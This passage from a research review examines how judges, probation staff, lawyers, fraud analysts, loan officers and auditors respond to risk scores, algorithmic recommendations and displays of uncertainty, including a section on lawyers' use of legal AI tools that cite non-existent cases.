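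Participants' average estimate of the chance that he would commit another crime within a year rose from 17% for "low" to 37% for "moderate", 51% for "high" and 55% for "very high". But individual estimates ranged from 0% to 50% for the low-risk version and from 0% to 90% for the high-risk one, so readers interpreted the same phrase very differently, as they did with hedged wording. When asked about an unnamed youth in the "high" category, probation staff put the chance of a new crime at 61% on average, compared with 56% for judges. A judge who reads "high risk" in a probation officer's report may therefore infer a slightly lower risk than the officer meant.

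The researchers then told participants that Michael had tested positive for marijuana while on probation, and asked how likely they were to revoke his probation and place him in a residential facility. The risk category had no significant direct effect on their answers. Participants who gave him a higher chance of reoffending were more likely to choose placement, by about 2 percentage points for every 10-point difference in their estimates. McPhee and colleagues conclude that officials act on their own reading of the category. The data also fit the possibility that stricter people both expect more crime and favour harsher measures.

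The case was also poorly suited to detecting an effect on decisions. On average, participants put the chance that they would revoke Michael's probation at only 10.5%, and most preferred something like a warning or treatment, so the category was unlikely to change their decisions. A case that divided officials evenly would be a stronger test.

The risk categories may also affect decisions less in practice than the published estimates imply. The researchers excluded 221 people who failed questions about basic facts of the case, including 123 who failed the question about Michael's risk level. The estimates therefore come from people who had noticed and remembered the label.

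Adding a percentage to each category would remove much of the disagreement, but only where someone has calculated that percentage. Thirty-three participants said their local tool reported the percentage chance of reoffending, but eighteen of them worked in states whose tools had no such percentages available.

### When a recommendation comes with the score

Adding a recommendation to a score seems to affect judges much more than any change of format. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 real bail decisions in Kentucky from March 2011 to June 2013. A court officer calculated each defendant's points from the checklist and described the case by phone to a judge, who then decided within minutes. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but did not give the points.

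On 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Officers calculated risk the same way as before, so the change is a natural experiment on the recommendation itself. If judges used recommendations only as information about risk, judges who already knew a defendant's risk level would have had no reason to change their decisions.

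Risk scores did change judges' bail decisions. Before the law, judges released about 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, this share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, who saw no similar rise.

Albright also compared defendants just above and just below a cut-off. People with 13 and 14 points are nearly alike, but 13 points counts as "moderate" and 14 as "high". The table shows how much more often judges released people without money bail just below each cut-off than just above it.

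| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high (13 or 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Low or moderate (5 or 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

At the upper cut-off, the difference grew by 6.2 points once only one side had a recommendation. Some of the original 6.5-point difference came from the label and some from prior felony convictions, which are more common just above the cut-off. Both the label and the convictions also differed before the law, so subtracting the earlier figure removes their effect.

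The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional. Albright can correct for this using the lower cut-off, because people on both sides of it received the same recommendation. The effect of the risk label there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points once every judge heard it, so judges had probably heard it in about 80% of cases before. After correcting for the remaining 20%, Albright puts the effect of the recommendation at 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges released only 16% of people with a score of 14 without money bail, so this is an increase of 30% to 40%.

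The estimates from before the law are less certain because they rest on less than three months of data, but another comparison supports them. Judges could easily tell, even without a label, that people accused of a misdemeanour who had no risk factors were low risk. Release without money bail still rose in this group by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

At the lower cut-off, judges' treatment of people with 5 and 6 points differed by about 10 percentage points after the law, even though the recommendation was the same for both. The only obvious difference was the label, "low" or "moderate". Judges could not know that a "moderate" defendant was one point away from "low" and seven points away from another "moderate" defendant. A label can therefore affect real decisions even when it doesn't recommend anything. The juvenile court experiment did not detect this effect.

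### Why do judges follow recommendations?

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can prove that a person she detained would have done no harm. She therefore has a personal reason to be strict. A recommendation to release weakens that reason, because she can say that she followed the state's guidance.

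*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or were rearrested changed little, so the extra caution seems to have benefited the judges more than the public.

The Kentucky data show that the recommendation did more than tell judges about risk, but they can't establish that blame was the reason. The recommendation was also a statement by the legislature, and some judges may have changed their decisions because they felt they should respect it. Others may have preferred not to give a reason. A software company's suggestion would not carry the same authority, so the Kentucky result may overstate the effect of a similar message in a commercial product.

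If fear of blame is an important reason that recommendations affect decisions, vignette studies will underestimate that effect, because participants can't be blamed for what they decide about an invented defendant. In a student project, Reuter showed 122 criminal justice professionals a case with no risk score, with a score, or with a score and a guideline. Neither addition affected their confidence. The project did not test their decisions, and such surveys are weak grounds for concluding that guidelines have no influence in a courtroom.

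### Who sets the threshold?

When a risk tool recommends a decision, it replaces the judge's threshold with someone else's. Under Kentucky's cut-off of 14 points, the tool recommended release without money bail in 90% of cases, when judges had been granting it in 32%. Albright calculates that a cut-off of about 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature could have chosen either cut-off without changing any of the predictions. Turning "30% risk" into "release" is therefore a policy decision, even if it looks like a simpler way to present the same information.

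Albright measured the bail that judges set, not how many of the people they released missed court or committed crimes, so the result doesn't show whether the policy was a good one. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. This doesn't necessarily contradict Albright's result. Defendants who could have paid bail would have gone home anyway, so releasing more people without money bail may not greatly reduce the number in jail.

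The recommendation also helped White defendants more than Black defendants. In slides from an earlier stage of the research, Albright calculates that if judges had always followed it, 91.5% of Black defendants and 94.8% of White defendants would have avoided money bail. After the law, only 36.7% and 46% did. Judges departed from the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same score, partly because judges with many Black defendants responded less to it in general.

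The pawn shop experiment had a similar result. Participants took the risk level into account when the man was White, but mostly chose release with conditions when he was Black, even if his risk was low. With only about 60 participants for each combination of race and risk, this result is weak evidence by itself, but it is more convincing alongside thousands of real decisions.

Judges who override a recommendation may have information that the tool lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this for bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using methods that account for the missing outcomes of people who stayed in jail. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. This is a strong argument for taking the tool's ranking of defendants seriously, but it doesn't establish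 how many of them judges should release.

### Lawyers and language models

Lawyers face a different kind of uncertain advice, because a language model can write a legal argument that cites a case that doesn't exist or a real case that doesn't support the point. The researcher Damien Charlotin has documented around 1,400 cases worldwide in which AI errors reached a court filing, according to LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Specialised products don't eliminate the problem. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an American appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, an AI tool offered through the legal research service Westlaw.

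Asking a chatbot how sure it is would be a poor safeguard against wrong legal advice. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested systems on questions about Indian contract law and counted wrong verdicts given with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The rate of these errors was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied outdated rules, and its stated confidence averaged 9.1, so a lawyer who relied on that number would have almost no way to tell an outdated answer from a current one.

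A research tool could signal uncertainty better by marking each citation as checked or unchecked, showing a confidence label based on its past accuracy, or declining to answer. But no one appears to have published a randomised trial of such displays with practising lawyers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of research on legal AI, instead describes studies of invented information from general chatbots, errors in commercial research tools, law professors' preferences between AI and human answers, and the accuracy of AI at verifying citations.

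The existing trials mostly test whether AI helps at all, and their participants are law students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial with two newer tools. OpenAI's o1-preview model reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal product, looks up relevant sources and bases its answers on them.

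LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that the trial included 127 students. Each completed six assignments, two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. Students did better work with AI on four of the six assignments and were 50% to 130% more productive on five of the six.

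The result most relevant to uncertainty concerns invented material. A summary of the 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that work done with o1-preview contained some invented material, while work done with Vincent contained about as much as work done without AI. The trial can't show whether Vincent's sources explain the difference, because the two tools also use different models. If the sources did help, they may have prevented the AI from making things up, or they may have made it easier for students to catch its mistakes. Only the second would be an effect of how the AI's answers were presented.

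In a later trial at the University of Minnesota, students who used AI to synthesise legal materials improved their work by 50% to 70%, and they still did better afterwards in a task without it, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. But AI tended to make first-rate drafts worse while improving weak ones, as TaxProf Blog notes. This suggests that the strongest students would have benefited from a good signal of which AI suggestions were likely to be worse than their own work. Practising lawyers may be in that position more often because they know more law than students do.

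Unlike a radiologist looking at a faint shadow, a lawyer can look up a citation and read the case. An "unchecked" mark could therefore be more useful than a percentage, because lawyers would know what to do next. But a "checked" mark could mislead them. Physicians accepted much more wrong advice from a language model when a source seemed to support it, and lawyers might likewise assume that a "checked" case supports the argument when the software has only confirmed that it exists. To test this, researchers would need to plant both invented cases and real cases that the AI has misread, then count how many of each end up in the lawyers' finished work.

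## How do lenders, auditors and analysts respond?

Financial decisions are easier to evaluate than bail decisions because mistakes usually lose a measurable amount of money. A shop that accepts a stolen card loses the goods and the payment, and a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. Researchers can therefore measure a display's effect in money as well as in correct answers, and the two measures can give different results. Few studies of financial decisions varied how a system showed its uncertainty. Most varied whether professionals saw a score, where the advice came from, or how freely they could depart from it.

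### Fraud analysts and doubtful orders

Online shops commonly use a model to score each card payment for fraud risk. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) studies a retailer whose scores run from 0 to 1,000. Software approves orders that score below 500 and rejects those above 617. Analysts review the rest, plus some orders that the retailer's own rules flag. They therefore mainly see the orders the model is least sure about, as radiologists would under the deferral system CoDoC.

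Two experiments tested the same three professional analysts on past orders from this retailer. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first showed the analysts only the order details, then added the model's score, and finally added an explanation of the score. The explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, in green if they lowered it and in red if they raised it. The researchers compared three standard methods of producing these lists.

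Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with more orders and made it more like the analysts' real work. In their version, 15% of the orders were fraudulent, which is the actual rate among reviewed orders, whereas Jesus and colleagues had used 50%. Analysts could also escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

| | Accuracy, 2021 | Time per order, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time per order, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
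|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| With score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| With score and explanation | 56.5% to 59.7% | 43 to 50 s | 80.9% to 83.2% | 58 to 67 s | 9.7% to 11.6% |

The score made the analysts faster in both experiments, but their accuracy fell by 11 points in 2021 and rose by almost 6 in 2022. The 2022 result deserves more weight because it is based on 500 orders per display instead of 200, and because the 2021 fall was not significant by the usual 5% standard. Amarasinghe and colleagues add that analysts who expect fraud to be rare may do badly when half the orders are fraudulent.

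Even in 2022, accuracy was a poor measure of the analysts' work. Someone who approved every order would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with any display. But approving a fraudulent order costs the retailer much more than rejecting an honest one. The researchers put the cost of approving fraud at three times the order's value, including the risk of attracting more fraud, and the cost of rejecting an honest order at 0.8 times its value. The 0.8 consists of 0.5 for the chance of losing the sale and 0.3 for a one-in-ten chance of losing future purchases worth three times the order.

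With these costs, an analyst should reject an order when its chance of fraud is above 0.8 ÷ 3.8, or 21%. Approving everything would lose about 13% of the revenue that perfect decisions would bring in, assuming fraudulent and honest orders have the same average value. The analysts lost 8.9% with the score and 9.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The score led them to reject fewer honest orders (12% instead of 19%), but they still missed about half of the fraud.

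The retailer would benefit more clearly from the time saved. Analysts escalated 5.9% of orders without the score and 2.2% with it. The researchers counted ten minutes for each escalation, so this drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order. Analysts also said they were sure of 12% of their decisions without the score and 24% with it.

Explanations did not significantly reduce the money lost, and they generally slowed the analysts down. The analysts rated lists of randomly chosen features lower than real explanations but performed about as well with them. Real explanations made the analysts more confident without improving their decisions, as Chanda and colleagues also found with dermatologists.

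These results come from three people and one retailer. The analysts always saw the displays in the same order, so practice could explain some of the gain in speed, though it can't easily explain why they slowed down again when the explanations appeared. Neither experiment compared the score with a plain "approve" or "reject", so they can't establish whether showing the model's uncertainty helps. The scores in the review band were also all in the middle of the scale, so they gave analysts little basis for telling one order from another.

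### Loan specialists did better with less detail

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, did vary the display, in a vignette study of 149 American loan officers, underwriters and loan processors. The participants had 12 years of experience on average. They saw simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit and earned 10 cents for each correct decision, meaning that they approved a loan that the borrower repaid on time or denied one that the borrower did not. Each specialist judged ten applications with each of these displays, in random order:

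| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| AI's probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the AI's score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the AI's score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the AI's score was above 70 | 67% |

Specialists who saw the exact probability were 2 percentage points more accurate, though the difference could be chance. Those who saw only whether the score was above or below 50, a display that hid most of the AI's uncertainty, were another 4 points more accurate and took about 3 seconds less per application.

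Less information can help. Suppose a loan officer gives her own view and the AI's equal weight by averaging their log-odds, and approves loans she thinks are more likely than not to be repaid. She knows that applicants with scores above 50 repay 80% of the time on average.

| Her own estimate | AI's probability | Her estimate after seeing the probability | Her estimate after seeing "above 50" |
|---|---|---|---|
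| 30% | 60% | 44%, denies | 57%, approves |
| 15% | 90% | 56%, approves | 46%, denies |

If the AI already knows everything the lender does, she should approve both loans. Showing her "Above 50" instead of the exact figure corrects her decision on the 60% applicant, because it groups him with stronger ones. But it also makes the 90% applicant look weaker than he is, so she wrongly denies him. The simpler display helps overall only if cases like the 60% applicant's are more common, as they apparently were in this experiment.

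The experiment favoured a display that pushes people towards the AI's answer, because the AI had all the information in the applications and the specialists' own judgement added nothing to its prediction. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right 82% of the time. A loan officer who has met the borrower, or a radiologist who knows the patient's history, may have information the AI lacks, so not seeing how close a case was could harm their decisions more.

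The display also has to use the right cut-off, since 30 and 70 brought no clear benefit. Fifty was right here because participants lost the same amount from either kind of mistake. A lender that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should approve only applicants whose chance of repayment is above 83%. Whoever chooses the cut-off therefore makes part of the decision, as with Kentucky's bail recommendations.

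When the specialists could choose a display, 69 chose the probability, 45 chose a cut-off and 35 chose no AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that using each person's past decisions to choose the best cut-off for them would raise accuracy by a further 2.5 points. However, Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, argues from a mathematical model that people's errors in using information are hardest to correct through the display in decisions where information is most valuable.

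### Room to disagree with the model

Field studies of lending have mostly tested how much freedom lenders should have to depart from a model's recommendation. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with Credit2B, a platform that recommends credit limits for business customers. Its users are suppliers that act as lenders by letting customers pay later. The researchers randomly gave about half of the 428 lenders a slider that started at the recommended limit. These lenders could move it up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer, while the others continued to see a single figure.

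Lenders with the slider departed further from the model's recommendations, and their customers' payment defaults fell by 13% more than those of the other lenders' customers. The improvement was concentrated among private companies without social media accounts, which have little public information available. Among customers with many competing suppliers, payment performance worsened relative to that of the other lenders' customers. Lenders with the slider may have accepted that risk to win business, since their orders also grew more. The researchers followed the results for only two months.

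Users might take a slider that allows large changes as a sign that the model's output is uncertain. Costello and colleagues considered this and found similar results when they controlled for the slider's range. But they did not vary the range at random, so the experiment provides little evidence about displays of uncertainty.

It is also unclear how the slider helped. Sutherland points out in *Technology is changing lending* that the extra changes were concentrated among newer customers, about whom lenders had less time to gather private information. He suggests that the slider may have made some accounts more noticeable. Costello and colleagues reply that lenders investigate newer customers thoroughly at the start, when the model has few past payments to learn from.

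*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. This seems to conflict with Dreyfuss and Hoong's result, where the best display pushed people towards the AI. The two results can both be right if the loan officers had information about borrowers that the AI lacked.

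Evidence from a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, fits this explanation. The lender moved from human to AI decisions in 2021, then from mid-2023 let officers decide with the AI's recommendations, according to the slides *The value of Man in AI and Man*. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved when decisions used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database. This is one company, and officers at a lender with different data might add less.

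Sending the hardest cases to humans does not always work. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car loans in which an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters, with default rates 6.8% lower. The humans did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complex ones. A display that draws attention to doubtful applications will help only if the lender knows something useful about them.

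A score can affect people before they see it. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, a randomised trial at one bank, access to credit scores made loan committees more productive and lending more profitable. Committee members also put in more effort when they expected a score to become available. A study that compares only decisions made after people see a score could miss this effect. Su (2025) registered another trial, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, in which a random group of a bank's loan officers can use an AI assistant.

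### Auditors and the source of an estimate

Auditors check figures that a company's managers have estimated, such as a bank's expected loan losses. If other evidence points to a different figure, the auditor can propose an adjustment. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the contradictory evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. The difference was greatest when the managers had based their estimate on relatively objective inputs.

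The experiment varied the source of the evidence, not its stated uncertainty, but the two may be related. Suppose managers expect losses of $10 million and the AI estimates $12 million. An interval of $11.5 million to $12.5 million around the AI's estimate would suggest that the managers' figure is too low, while an interval of $8 million to $16 million would be consistent with it. An auditor who sees only "$12 million" has to guess how wide the interval is, and may assume that an AI is less certain than a specialist.

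Researchers could test this by varying the source and the width of the interval independently. If auditors treated the AI and the specialist alike once both gave an interval, the original difference probably came from assumptions about uncertainty. If they still made smaller adjustments in response to the AI's evidence, they would be discounting it for another reason.

Auditors may rely on general impressions of a system when they have little information about a particular estimate. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, argue that auditors probably use whether a source is human as a mental shortcut, especially when they are not thinking hard about the evidence. How a firm describes its AI's ability to adapt also affects how much people rely on the AI, according to Gies College of Business (2025). An interval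 could show an auditor whether today's estimate is more uncertain than yesterday's, which neither of these cues does.

### When a range should change the amount

As with planning nurses' shifts, a range matters more when someone has to choose an amount, such as a credit limit or a reserve against losses, than when they only have to approve or reject. Suppose a company's treasurer has to decide how much cash to keep for next month's bills. The bills are forecast to total $100 million, with the possible totals following a bell curve around that figure. The company will need an expensive emergency loan if the treasurer keeps too little cash, and will lose interest if the treasurer keeps too much.

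The nurses' rule also applies to the treasurer. If a missing dollar costs twice as much as an idle one, the treasurer should stop adding money when the chance of needing the next dollar falls to one in three. If it costs nine times as much, the treasurer should continue until that chance falls to one in ten. The table gives the best amount for two 95% intervals.

| Cost of a missing dollar compared with an idle one | Best amount if the interval is $90m to $110m | Best amount if the interval is $60m to $140m | Saving in average cost compared with holding $100m |
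|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $100m | $100m | None |
| Twice | $102m | $109m | 9% |
| Nine times | $107m | $126m | 56% |

If the two mistakes cost the same, the interval makes no difference. Even when one costs twice as much as the other, using the interval perfectly saves only 9% compared with ignoring it. The saving in dollars is four times as large with the wide interval as with the narrow one because the average cost of mistakes is already four times as large.

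Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, asked participants to choose how much of a product to make, with one kind of error costing twice as much as the other. For some participants, making too little cost more, and for others, making too much did. This task can show whether people adjust their decisions in the right direction, but under the assumptions above, they can gain little money by doing so. A cost ratio of nine to one would better test whether an interval can substantially reduce costs.

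### Scenarios and the appeal of narrow ranges

Best-case and worst-case scenarios also show that a forecast could be wrong, but they can make decisions worse. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal gave people figures for past demand, with or without scenarios for the coming period. People's production decisions were further from the best level when they had the scenarios. The researchers attribute this to participants putting more weight on a single past observation, which strengthened their tendency to mistake random movements for real changes.

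A scenario also leaves out the probability, which the treasurer in the example needs. She can't tell from "Demand could reach $140 million" whether the chance is 2% or 20%, and a vivid story about a boom may make that outcome seem more likely. A designer who uses scenarios should therefore at least attach a probability to each.

How much people like a range depends on its width. In *The appeal of vague financial forecasts*, Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011) examined 11 years of companies' earnings forecasts and found that companies with more uncertain earnings were more likely to give a range. In three experiments on investors' attitudes, participants liked slightly imprecise forecasts most, and liked forecasts less as the range widened. Du and colleagues conclude that investors want forecasts to be as precise as the evidence allows, but no more so.

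That preference is sensible if investors can tell how much precision the evidence allows. But the experiments tested which forecasts appealed to people, not whether people made better investments. Neither these experiments nor the scenario experiment shows how professionals would use an AI system's intervals. Court practitioners' preferences were a poor guide to which displays affected their judgements, and the same could be true here.

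A forecaster who wants to please clients has a reason to make the interval too narrow. Suppose the honest interval for the treasurer's cash needs is $60 million to $140 million, but the software shows $90 million to $110 million. If a missing dollar costs nine times as much as an idle one, she will hold $107 million instead of $126 million. Her average costs will be about two thirds higher than with the honest interval, even though the central forecast is the same.
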